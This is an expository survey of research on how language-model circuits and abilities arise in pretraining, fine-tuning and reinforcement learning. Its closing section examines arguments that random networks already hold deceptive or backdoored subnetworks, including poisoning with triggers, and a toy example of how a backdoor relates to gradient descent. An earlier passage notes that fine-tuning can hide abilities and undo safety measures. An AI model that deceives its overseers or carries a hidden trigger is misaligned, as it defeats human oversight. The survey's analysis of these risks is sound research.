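If the circuit's design comes from the task and the architecture, it should form at a similar point in different runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tested this for previous-token heads in Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from throughout training. It compared nine runs with different seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In nearly all of them, strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation. The heads' positions varied much more than their timing.

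Trott also points out that attending to the previous token seems useful in itself for predicting text. This further weakens the original puzzle for real language models, since training could produce this half of the circuit even if no induction head used it.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, report that a simple equation based on batch size and context length predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Whether they form depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens recur in the text and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second.

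Batch size may explain a large difference between studies in how much text models see before these heads form. Ordinary training forms induction heads in Fittschen and colleagues' 127-million-weight model after roughly 15 to 30 million words, while Pythia's previous-token heads appear after 50 to 100 times as much text. But Fittschen and colleagues use small batches of 16,384 tokens, so their 15 to 30 million words amount to about 1,300 to 2,600 steps, which is not far from Pythia's 1,000. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the number of weight updates matters more than the amount of text.

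Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changed when induction heads formed in four small Pythia models. They estimated how much each training example contributed to the heads, then retrained the models with the same seeds on altered data. Leaving out the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads. Repeating those examples made them form earlier, while leaving out or repeating random examples had little effect. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code.

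The heads still ended up about equally strong in every version. Even when Chen and colleagues ignored 95% of the examples during training, the induction score kept rising. The circuit therefore doesn't depend on a small set of examples. Many different examples in ordinary text lead a transformer to form it, and the influential ones mainly affect how fast it forms.

A competing circuit can also hinder the formation of an induction head. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 work, analyses a network that can either copy from the context with an induction head or memorise common pairs, such as "Alan" and "Turing". Memorising comes first because it requires only one of the directions in the analysis to grow, whereas the induction head requires three. Wherever memorising gives the right answer,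 no error remains to train the induction head.

Let $r$ be the proportion of tokens too rare to memorise, and $v$ the proportion of common tokens that appear with an unusual partner. Once memorisation is complete, the induction head's gradient shrinks to a fraction of about

$$r + (1-r)\,v$$

of what it would otherwise be. If 10% of tokens are rare and 20% of common tokens have an unusual partner, that fraction is 0.28. Repetition within the context has the opposite effect. When the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in a long context, the gradient is about $b$ times as large. In this competition the data matter a great deal, and the theorem applies whichever random weights the network started with.

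### Which heads take on the role

The random weights have more influence over which heads form the circuit. All eight second-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' network became induction heads to some degree, but one was much stronger than the others. That head alone gave about 98% accuracy, as did the other seven together.

Singh and colleagues then retrained the network eight times from the same initial weights, each time with only one of these heads switched on. Every head learned the task, though some took longer. The fastest was the one that had emerged first and become strongest in the full network, which suggests that the heads were competing, much as frequencies compete to dominate a neuron in modular addition. The rest of the order was less predictable. The head that came second in the full network was the third slowest on its own. Across five sets of initial weights, heads that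 learned quickly alone tended to become strong in the full network, but the relationship was fairly weak.

The initial weights also affected how the first layer passes information to the second. Singh and colleagues took trained first layers from three runs with different initial weights and attached each one to the same untrained second layer. All three contained working previous-token heads, but the second layer learned far faster with the first layer from its own run. A network can encode the same information along many directions in its activations, and the random initial weights seem to influence which ones a run uses.

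Singh and colleagues found "little to no differences" when they changed the order of the data but kept the initial weights. This result and the experiment on the first layers are together what we would expect if the initial weights favour a particular version of the circuit. But they mention the data-order result only briefly and give no figures for which heads ended up forming the circuit.

Musat and colleagues examined the role of the initial weights more systematically, in a network with three layers and one head per layer. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so it can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. They varied the initial strength of two connections and recorded which circuit formed:

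- $\beta$ is the matching step between layers 1 and 2.
- $\beta''$ is the matching step between layers 2 and 3.

The starting values determined which circuit won. The boundaries between the 2–3 circuit and each of its rivals were sharp, so a tiny change in the starting values could switch the result from one circuit to another. The boundary was gradual between the 1–2 and 1–3 circuits, which share a previous-token head in layer 1 and so partly help each other.

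The circuit that started strongest was not always the one that formed. A large $\beta''$ tended to favour the 2–3 circuit, as expected, but a larger $\beta$ seemed to help the 1–3 circuit, which doesn't use the $\beta$ connection. The 1–2 circuit seemed to need both values to be large, although $\beta''$ belongs to the 2–3 circuit. Musat and colleagues suggest that a large $\beta''$ strengthens the 2–3 circuit enough to suppress the 1–3 circuit, which allows the 1–2 circuit to form. The initial weights clearly favoured some circuits, but the circuits also interacted in the way that Martinelli and colleagues say the lottery picture ignores.

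Musat and colleagues restricted the training of a two-layer network to four directions in weight space, three for the induction head and one for memorisation. The network learned almost as it did without the restriction, so they describe the induction head as a winning lottery ticket. This is a looser use of the term than Frankle and Carbin's, whose winning ticket is a set of individual weights that succeeds because of its initial values. Each of the four directions changes many weights together, and Musat and colleagues derive them theoretically from the structure of the task. Equivalent directions exist for any random initialisation, not just a lucky one.

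### One random start, different heads

Fittschen and colleagues obtained what looks like the opposite result in a larger model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They studied whether a short first round of training on one kind of data helps a model learn English afterwards. The first round used ordinary text, sequences of part-of-speech tags such as "noun" and "verb", or strings of matching brackets. Before the second round, they kept the transformer's body but replaced the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the embeddings and the output layer. For comparison, some models skipped the first round and started with a random body.

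They trained each body on English three times with different seeds and checked which heads became induction heads. The overlap between two runs is the number of induction heads they share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Body at the start of English training | Induction heads common to all three runs | Different induction heads across the runs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 12 | 0.00 |
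| Trained on brackets | 0 | 19 | 0.03 |
| Trained on part-of-speech tags | 4 | 5 | 0.87 |
| Trained on English | 3 | 4 | 0.83 |

When the first round of training used English or part-of-speech tags, the induction heads that all three runs shared were exactly the ones that had formed in that round. Training on brackets had formed no induction heads, and the ones that formed later appeared in different places in each run. A trained circuit therefore stays where it formed, but a random body doesn't determine where the circuit will form.

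Fittschen and colleagues conclude that neither the architecture nor the initialization determines the position of these heads. Their experiment doesn't fully support the claim about initialization. The three runs started with the same random weights in the body of the model, but their seeds changed the data order, the tokenizer and the random embeddings. The embeddings and output layer hold about a fifth of the model's weights, so the runs did not share a full initialization. The experiment also can't show which of the three changes moved the heads.

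It is therefore unclear whether the result conflicts with Singh and colleagues' finding about data order. The new embeddings or tokenizers might have changed where the heads formed, with data order making little difference in either study. Or data order might matter more in the larger model. That would fit the lottery ticket experiments, in which data order affected larger networks more than LeNet. Repeating Fittschen and colleagues' experiment with fixed embeddings and a fixed tokenizer would show which explanation is right.

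Musat and colleagues' sharp boundaries suggest how the initial weights could matter in both cases. Their network has three possible circuits, whereas a model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so a random start may often lie close to a boundary between several possible circuits. The initial weights could then rule out most pairs, while small differences in the data decide among the rest. This is a guess, because nobody has mapped these boundaries in a model of that size.

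### Transplanted circuits

Training on English first gave Fittschen and colleagues' models a large head start. To measure how much of that head start came from the induction circuit, they copied parts of a model trained on 100 million words into a random one, then trained the resulting model on 30 million words of English. They compared its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, with that of models started from fully random weights or from the complete trained body. In the table, 0% means no better than the random start and 100% means as good as the complete body. Layer 0 is the first layer.

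| What the random model received | Share of the head start |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 14% |
| Layer 0 and four induction heads | 39% |
| Layer 0 and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| Layer 0 and all six of these heads | 79% |
| Layer 0 and six other trained heads from the same layers | 37% |
| The six circuit heads without layer 0 | 15% |
| A hand-built version of the circuit | 102% |

Fittschen and colleagues got a matching result from the reverse experiment, in which they replaced layer 0 and the six circuit heads with random weights and kept the rest of the trained body. Only 6% of the head start remained.

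Layer 0 matters because it adds the same signal at every position. A previous-token head has to attend one position back whatever the tokens are, and this constant signal lets it do so. Without it, the transplanted heads don't work properly. Transplanting only the previous-token heads helps more than transplanting only the induction heads, probably because training can add the missing induction heads more easily than missing previous-token heads.

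To make the hand-built version, Fittschen and colleagues measured how each part of the trained circuit worked, then wrote parts with the same function into random weights without copying any trained weights. Before any training, the four hand-built induction heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on the repeated-token test. After 30 million words of training, the model's perplexity was 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the complete trained body and 88.4 for the random start. The hand-built version therefore achieved 102% of the trained body's improvement over the random start, and the 2% difference is within the variation between seeds.

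This shows that the circuit's function is enough to produce the head start, which doesn't require knowledge of English hidden in the trained weights and doesn't come just from weights that are generally easier to train. The transplant also worked when most of the surrounding weights were random, whereas a single random neuron often made Martinelli and colleagues' small winning tickets fail. This is probably because the transplanted circuit was already functional, while a winning ticket has only promising initial weights and still has to be trained.

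An early induction circuit saves a model training time, but the benefit is temporary. After 10 million words, the best model that had started with English had a perplexity 45% lower than the random start. After 300 million words, the difference was about 1%, because the random models had long since formed induction circuits of their own. By then, a body trained on brackets did slightly better than one trained on English, although bracket training had given it no induction heads.

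These transplant experiments used one architecture, one amount of training, and three seeds. The transplanted parts include all of layer 0 and make up nearly a tenth of the transformer body, so they are not a minimal circuit.

### Other heads and features across runs

Induction heads may be unusually consistent because copying is so useful for predicting text. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all the attention heads in language models trained from different random weights. They trained 50 copies of most of their designs and five copies of the largest, which had 12 layers and 124 million weights. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each of the other copies, then averaged those similarities.

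In a model with eight layers, the average consistency score was close to 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least consistent, especially in deeper models. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly, so movement between layers explained little of the inconsistency. In the later layers, the less consistent heads tended to affect the model's output more than others in the same layer.

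Even unrelated heads have some similarity, because attention can't be negative and the first token can attend only to itself. Choosing the best match raises the score further. A score of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the mechanism is the same, and the differences between layers are more informative than the scores themselves.

Bali and colleagues also found that weight decay made heads considerably more similar across copies, while the activity passed between layers was fairly similar throughout. If a change in the training method makes different random starts end up with more similar heads, the random draw alone can't determine those heads. This complements the large-batch result for lottery tickets, where less noisy training made the initial weights matter more.

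According to Trott, two circuits can correspond in what they do, when they form, where they are, how they connect to other parts of the model, or how their weights are arranged. Across training runs, induction heads are alike in function and in their connection to previous-token heads, and they tend to form at similar times. Their exact positions differ, and Singh and colleagues' experiment with swapped first layers suggests that their internal codes also differ. The random initial weights mainly affect aspects of the circuit that matter little to what the model can do.

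Features smaller than a whole head are harder to follow. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) studied them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to describe a language model's activity by combining a few features from a large dictionary. Yang's had 2,048 features and was trained on the sixth layer of a Pythia model. Yang scored each feature by its purity, the proportion of its most strongly activating tokens that are the same part of speech, and asked how early in the autoencoder's training one could tell which features would end up pure.

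| Training step, out of 20,000 | Rank correlation with final purity |
|---|---|
| 46 | 0.03 |
| 178 | 0.06 |
| 261 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 |

At the start of training, a feature's purity did not predict its final purity, but by step 1,000, 5% of the way through, it was a useful predictor. The features in the top tenth by purity at that step reached an average purity of 0.82 by the end, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 for tokens chosen at random. Yang calls this a "feature lottery" that is drawn early in training, not at initialization.

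Pythia was already trained and stayed fixed during the experiment. The random start and the 5% mark refer to the autoencoder's training, so the result doesn't show when Pythia formed its own features.

A correlation near zero also does not show that the autoencoder's initial weights had no influence. Purity could miss slight initial advantages like those that help determine a neuron's frequency in modular addition. Retraining the autoencoder from the same initial weights, with the data in a different order, would show whether it learns the same features.

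## What fine-tuning finds in a pretrained model and what it adds

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a smaller amount of data, for example to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. Fine-tuning raises the same question of selection or construction, but it starts from learned weights, so "latent" here means latent in those weights. Pretraining may have built every ability that fine-tuning selects, so evidence of selection at this stage, like the tickets found in pretrained models, doesn't by itself show what was latent at random initialization.

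### Random changes to the pretrained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested how far pure selection can go at this stage. Their method, RandOpt, never computes a gradient:

1. Copy the pretrained weights $\theta$ and add a small random number to each, giving $\theta_i = \theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$. The noise $\epsilon_i$ comes from a bell curve, and $\sigma$ is 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
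2. Score the copy on 200 examples of the task.
3. Do this for 5,000 copies and keep the best 50.
4. Give each new question to all 50 copies and return the most common answer.

They tried RandOpt on six models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. For comparison they used PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, and evolution strategies, which makes many rounds of small random changes and moves the weights towards the ones that score well. All the methods had the same training compute. These are the accuracies for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights:

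| Task | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | 64.8% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 85.0% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 82.9% | 88.4% | 87.0% | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 60.6% | 63.1% | 63.5% | 69.9% | 73.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 28.7% | 28.0% | 27.9% | 33.1% | 35.4% |
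| MBPP (short Python programs) | 65.9% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 72.0% | 75.1% |
| ROCStories (put sentences in order) | 64.0% | 64.7% | 65.8% | 65.7% | 64.5% |
| USPTO (classify chemical reactions) | 27.2% | 40.2% | 51.0% | 45.2% | 43.0% |

RandOpt combined 50 votes for each answer, while the other methods produced a single answer. When Gan and Isola added voting to the other methods, those methods reached about 79% on Countdown, still below RandOpt's 85.0%. RandOpt does much worse if it keeps only its best copy.

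Results on the other models varied more. RandOpt raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 10.8% to 63.6% on Countdown, but PPO and GRPO left that model at about 10%, so those two runs may have been badly tuned. On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, RandOpt reached only 8.4% on Countdown, below all three competing methods.

The size of the model matters because random search only works if good weights are common near the starting point. Gan and Isola define the density of solutions as

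$$\delta(m) = \Pr\big[s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta)+m\big],$$

the probability that a random change raises the score $s$ by at least $m$. Among 500 random copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, none matched or beat the original on GSM8K, and 8% did so on Countdown. At 32 billion weights, the proportions were 64% and 60%. A copy that behaved exactly like the original would count as a match, so part of this rise may only mean that larger models tolerate random changes better. But the proportion of copies that beat the original by a clear margin also rose steadily with size. In larger models, the copies were also more specialised, and the ones that did best on one task often did worse on others.

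By contrast, when RandOpt started from random weights, it scored close to zero on Countdown at every model size. Gan and Isola reproduced this contrast in a small network that continues a curve from its first few points. They made 1,000 copies of the network with random changes to the weights and tested whether any could continue a straight line. Without pretraining, small changes hardly affected the output, and larger ones produced varied curves but no good continuations. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the copies continued the curve in different ways, and some fitted the line well. After pretraining on lines alone, the network continued the line correctly without any changes to its weights.

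So pretraining fills the weight space around the model with useful variants. This is consistent with finding supermasks in random networks, because a supermask typically removes at least half the weights, which takes the network much further from its starting point than these nearby variants are.

Some of the gains had little to do with reasoning. Gan and Isola examined the GSM8K questions that a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights got right only after RandOpt. For 19.0% of all test questions, the original model had already found the right answer but written it in a format that the automatic checker rejected. For another 12.3%, its original answer was wrong. Much of GRPO's improvement also came from formatting.

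### The same gains without changing any weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced RandOpt's gains and then showed that most of them don't require new weights. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Dufour and colleagues left the model frozen and added a random number to each token's logit, using the same numbers at every step and for every question. One variant might slightly prefer "so" to "then", for example, and another might prefer the reverse. As in RandOpt, they tested many variants, kept the best 50 and let them vote. They also tried plain voting, in which the unchanged model answers the question 50 times with some randomness. The table shows their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct:

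| Task | One answer | Plain voting | Random changes to weights | Random changes to logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 92.1% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.4% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% | 81.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 49.8% | 48.3% | 52.5% |

Plain voting with this model does better on Countdown than the 66.8% Gan and Isola had reported, so much of RandOpt's apparent advantage on that task seems to have come from a weak comparison. Choosing the best variants still helps weaker models, whose ordinary answers are too unreliable for voting. With a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, plain voting reached at most 34.3% on Countdown, whereas random changes to the weights reached 37.4%.

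A fixed preference for some words over others contains no arithmetic, so the frozen model must be supplying the skill. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights. Their language experiments also stop at models with 7 billion weights, whereas Gan and Isola measured density in models with up to 32 billion. But on both accounts, the pretrained model could already find many of the right answers, and testing and voting made it give them more often.

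Dufour and colleagues also compared the random weight changes with the linear formula around the pretrained weights. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the formula reproduced 89.7% of the cases in which a weight change altered the model's top choice of token. The figure fell to 75.9% at 0.002 and 47.2% at 0.004. The formula therefore accounts for most of the effect of the smaller changes, as we might expect from the earlier finding that it works much better around trained weights than around random ones.

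### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

Accuracy can't show whether fine-tuning reuses a circuit or replaces it with another that does the same job. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in small models whose abilities they controlled. They pretrained a transformer to count how often a letter occurs in a string. The letter was "a" in most examples and "b" in only one in a thousand. They then fine-tuned the model to count "b" on strings that always contained one more "b" than "a".

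The fine-tuned model did well on strings where the correct answer was one more than the number of "a"s, and badly on other strings. Apparently it was still counting "a" and had learned to add one. When Jain and colleagues removed between 5 and 15 neurons, the model went back to counting "a" correctly and got worse at its new task. They call the small added part a "wrapper".

Pruning is unlikely to have created the ability that appeared afterwards. This is a possibility, as with supermasks, because Jain and colleagues chose the neurons by how much their removal helped with the old task. But choosing a handful of neurons provides far less information than choosing among millions of weights, and a simple weighted sum of the model's internal activity recovered the number of "a"s without any pruning. Counting "a" was therefore still active in the sense used for random networks. However, the old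 ability did suffer in some models that Jain and colleagues fine-tuned with a higher learning rate.

Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, to stop writing plot twists. With one version of this training, only 12% of a model's stories still had a twist, the same as for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training both models to write twists, the model that had seen them in pretraining wrote them in 56% of its stories, and the other did in 31%. The earlier fine-tuning had evidently hidden the ability to write twists without removing it. Jain and colleagues warn that developers could therefore accidentally undo a safety measure when they fine-tune a model on something unrelated.

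*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) found similar reuse in a full-sized language model, Llama-7B. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, in statements such as "The apple is in box F", and the model has to say what one of them contains. Llama-7B gets 66% right, where chance is 14%. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, get 82%, although their fine-tuning data included nothing about boxes.

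In the original model, Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads that does the task as well as the whole model. The heads form four groups. The first collects information about each part of the text, and the second uses it to compute the position of the object in the box. The third passes that position to the end of the text, where the fourth uses it to fetch the object's name.

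They then switched off every attention head outside those 72 in the fine-tuned models. Goat-7B still got 73% right and FLoat-7B 72%, both higher than the full Llama-7B. Random sets of heads of the same size got almost nothing right. Each group of heads also did the same job as before. So fine-tuning kept the circuit in place and improved it, much as induction heads stayed where they had formed when models went through a second round of training.

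To find out which part had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same text and copied the output of one group of heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the output of only the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. This could work only if both models still represented the information in much the same way.

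But fine-tuning also brought more heads into the circuit. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. The additional heads performed the same functions as the original ones. The circuit's design therefore existed before fine-tuning, but more than half of its eventual heads were not yet contributing noticeably.

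Llama-7B could already do this task fairly well before fine-tuning, so the result might not apply to tasks the original model does badly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose five mathematical tasks of that kind, including addition and finding the least common multiple of two numbers. They compared circuits at successive points in fine-tuning. The connections between components changed two to three times as much as the components themselves, which mostly stayed the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganised the connections into a new circuit, in contrast to the additions that Prakash and colleagues found.

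This is good evidence of rewiring, though the comparison may exaggerate it. A component generally stays in a circuit as long as any of its important connections do, so connections will enter and leave the circuit more often than components even if the mechanism changes little. Unlike Prakash and colleagues, Wang and colleagues also didn't work out what each part of the circuits does.

When researchers altered some of the test questions and searched for the circuit again, the circuit changed much less in the pretrained model than in a randomly initialized one, even though the pretrained model usually got the answers wrong. Pretraining had therefore organised the components that handle these questions before the model could answer them, so fine-tuning didn't have to start from an arbitrary arrangement.

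### Pass@k and the dispute over reinforcement learning

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model learns from its own solutions instead, and training makes the ones that pass an automatic check more likely. The pretrained model has to produce a correct solution before training can reward it, so training seems to select from what the model can already do. But programs that learned games such as Go by reinforcement learning discovered strategies nobody had shown them.

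Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by allowing the models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The average pass@k over the two problems is then:

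| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is much better if it has one attempt, but the base model can solve more problems if it has a hundred.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, with models of up to 32 billion weights. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

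A model with many attempts might reach the right answer by luck. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25. The pattern was the same for programming problems, which are hard to solve by guessing because a program has to pass all its tests.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. It raised pass@k well above the base model's at every number of attempts. A base model can therefore gain new abilities from further training, at least when another model supplies the solutions.

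Pass@k measures how often a model succeeds, though, and when success is rare it is hard to tell whether the model has the ability. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will usually pass if it gets several thousand. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so they limit $k$ to practical values.

This matters most for long solutions. Suppose a problem needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,024 attempts and would probably not solve it even in 128 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem in 35% of attempts, even though the base model could already produce every step.

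*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving steps the model can already do until it can combine them into solutions the base model lacked. Several experiments show models combining skills in new ways. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown and found that trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and produce arithmetic expressions with structures that had not appeared in training. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems so that the answer to one was needed for the next. Training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-weight model's accuracy on three-part problems to 69.39%, compared with 40.27% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy here is an average over eight attempts, so it doesn't show that the base model would fail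 given hundreds of attempts.

Models don't always learn to combine their skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved many separate mathematical skills, but not performance on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy stayed close to zero in most tests that required a new kind of strategy.

*Select and Improve* (2026) controlled which strategies a model knew before reinforcement learning began. Some problems were suited to working forwards and others to working backwards. Some models had learned only one of these strategies from earlier fine-tuning examples, and others had learned both but chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught the models with both strategies to use the right one for each problem. It also extended models' abilities from problems with two to five steps to problems with six to nine. But models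 that knew only one strategy never developed the other, and their accuracy stopped rising at about 60% for forward reasoning and 50% for backward.

### Longer training and the dispute in 2026

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that most reinforcement learning runs are too short for a model to discover anything new. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports runs in which a model made almost no progress for a long time and then suddenly began to solve its training problems. This happened with two models, on artificial programming puzzles and on code that simulates bouncing balls. The paper presents this as evidence that models can discover new strategies through reinforcement learning.

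The delay and sudden success don't by themselves show that the strategy is new. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and makes eight attempts each time the problem comes up. It will have a success to learn from less than 1% of the time. Each success makes later ones more likely, so a rare ability could seldom appear for most of the run and then quickly become common. Induction heads produce a similar plateau and jump, for a related reason. To show that a strategy was new, researchers would need to check that the base model almost never uses it, even over many attempts.

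*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) made this kind of check on GSM8K with a mathematics model of 1.5 billion weights. It examined 29 problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token. With random sampling, the base model solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts, and it solved every one at least once in 64 attempts. The problems were clearly not far beyond the base model's abilities, so the result is weak evidence about harder ones. The study also found that short training mostly improved the format of the answers, while longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

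By late 2026, there is strong evidence that reinforcement learning makes existing skills more reliable, and reasonable evidence that it can combine them into longer solutions. There is much weaker evidence that it can produce a basic strategy the base model lacks. Theory gives some reason to expect this. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) explains that, in earlier theoretical work, reinforcement learning was shown in many cases to succeed only if the base model already produces good solutions often enough. That limit may move during training, because a model that has mastered short solutions is more likely to stumble on longer ones. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with much more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake the base model at high $k$, and experiments on models of this size can't settle what happens in the largest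 ones.

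## Unwanted behaviours: present from the start or produced by training

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis seem to imply that random networks already contain deceptive agents. A deceptive agent here is a system that behaves well throughout training and then behaves differently when an opportunity arises. If the argument is right, careful training may not be enough to prevent deception, because the deceptive agents were in the network before training began.

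### The argument for deceptive subnetworks

The argument has four premises:

1. Call the training that a developer actually carries out T.
2. A clever enough designer could construct another training process, T′. It would produce a network that behaves almost identically on the examples in T but does harm on certain other inputs.
3. By lottery ticket reasoning, the ticket that makes T′ work is already in the network when training on T begins.
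4. Training on T could plausibly find that same ticket, because the ticket does well on T and nothing in T counts against it.

A developer who used only T might therefore end up with a network that behaves as if T′ had trained it. Demski originally meant this as an argument against one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but later became less sure that it was silly.

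Premise 2 is well supported, since attackers can poison a training set so that a model works normally until a trigger appears in its input. The premise doesn't depend on any of the four senses of "already there", because it is only about what a network can become.

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what "ticket" means. Frankle and Carbin's winning ticket is a subnetwork that would learn the behaviour if T′ trained it. In this sense, the initial weights at most favour the behaviour, and nothing in the network is deceptive yet. If "ticket" means a strong ticket, the premise only requires that pruning can produce the behaviour, and the existence proofs for supermasks make it true of any large enough random network. But the same proofs show that the network also contains an honest subnetwork of the same size. A commenter on *Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, a summary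 of Demski's post, objects that a rock "contains" deceptive agents in the same sense, if we view it as a giant mixture of computations.

Wentworth's counting argument makes the alarming possibility that a random network already deceives even less likely than a ready-made dog detector, because a deceptive agent needs some model of its own training and a goal that extends beyond it.

Premise 4 requires training on T, not just T′, to lead to the deceptive ticket. The strongest argument for this uses Wentworth's tangent-space proposal, in which the tickets are all the functions the network can reach under a linear approximation around its initial parameters. Another commenter on the summary says that, on this view, training amounts to discarding every ticket without a perfect score and picking one of the rest at random. If high-scoring deceptive agents outnumber high-scoring honest ones, we should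 expect deception.

A small example shows the problem with the random choice. Suppose a network has two weights, which training can change by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. For an ordinary input, the slopes of the output with respect to these weights are 1 and 0, and the target in T is a rise of 1. For a trigger input, which doesn't appear in T, the slopes are 0.5 and 1. T′ adds the trigger, with a target of −1.

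| Training | $\Delta_1$ | $\Delta_2$ | Change for ordinary input | Change for trigger | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| T′ | 1 | −1.5 | +1 | −1 | 1.8 |

The harmful solution is within linear reach and, like the other, fits T perfectly. But gradient descent on T never changes $\Delta_2$, because the ordinary input's output doesn't depend on it. As long as the linear formula holds, gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that affect the training outputs, and it ends at the perfect solution closest to the start. A solution that must also meet the extra demands of T′ can't be closer, so training on T has no tendency to produce the backdoor.

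This answers the argument from backdoors, which concerns harmful behaviour that T neither rewards nor punishes. It doesn't cover a network that scores well on T *because* it deceives, since gradient descent would strengthen the deception. It also doesn't cover networks that leave the linear regime, as most practical ones do.

### Demski's demand for a starting point

One commenter on Demski's post suggested that benign tickets might outnumber the deceptive one, so that the network as a whole stays benign. Alternatively, the commenter suggested, the ticket might become deceptive only through T′, much as someone could be brainwashed to turn violent at a codeword. The "ticket" for the violence would then be just the person, who existed before the brainwashing and would be harmless without it.

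Another commenter thought that deception has to be fairly good before it is useful, so small updates might remove a weak tendency to deceive instead of strengthening it. The order in which networks learn gives this some support. Gradient descent usually builds simple, immediately useful features first, as when Musat and colleagues' network memorised common pairs before it formed an induction head. Deception seems to need several parts that are of little use alone. Induction heads seemed to as well, but half of that circuit turned out to be somewhat useful. Whether half-formed deception helps probably depends on the task.

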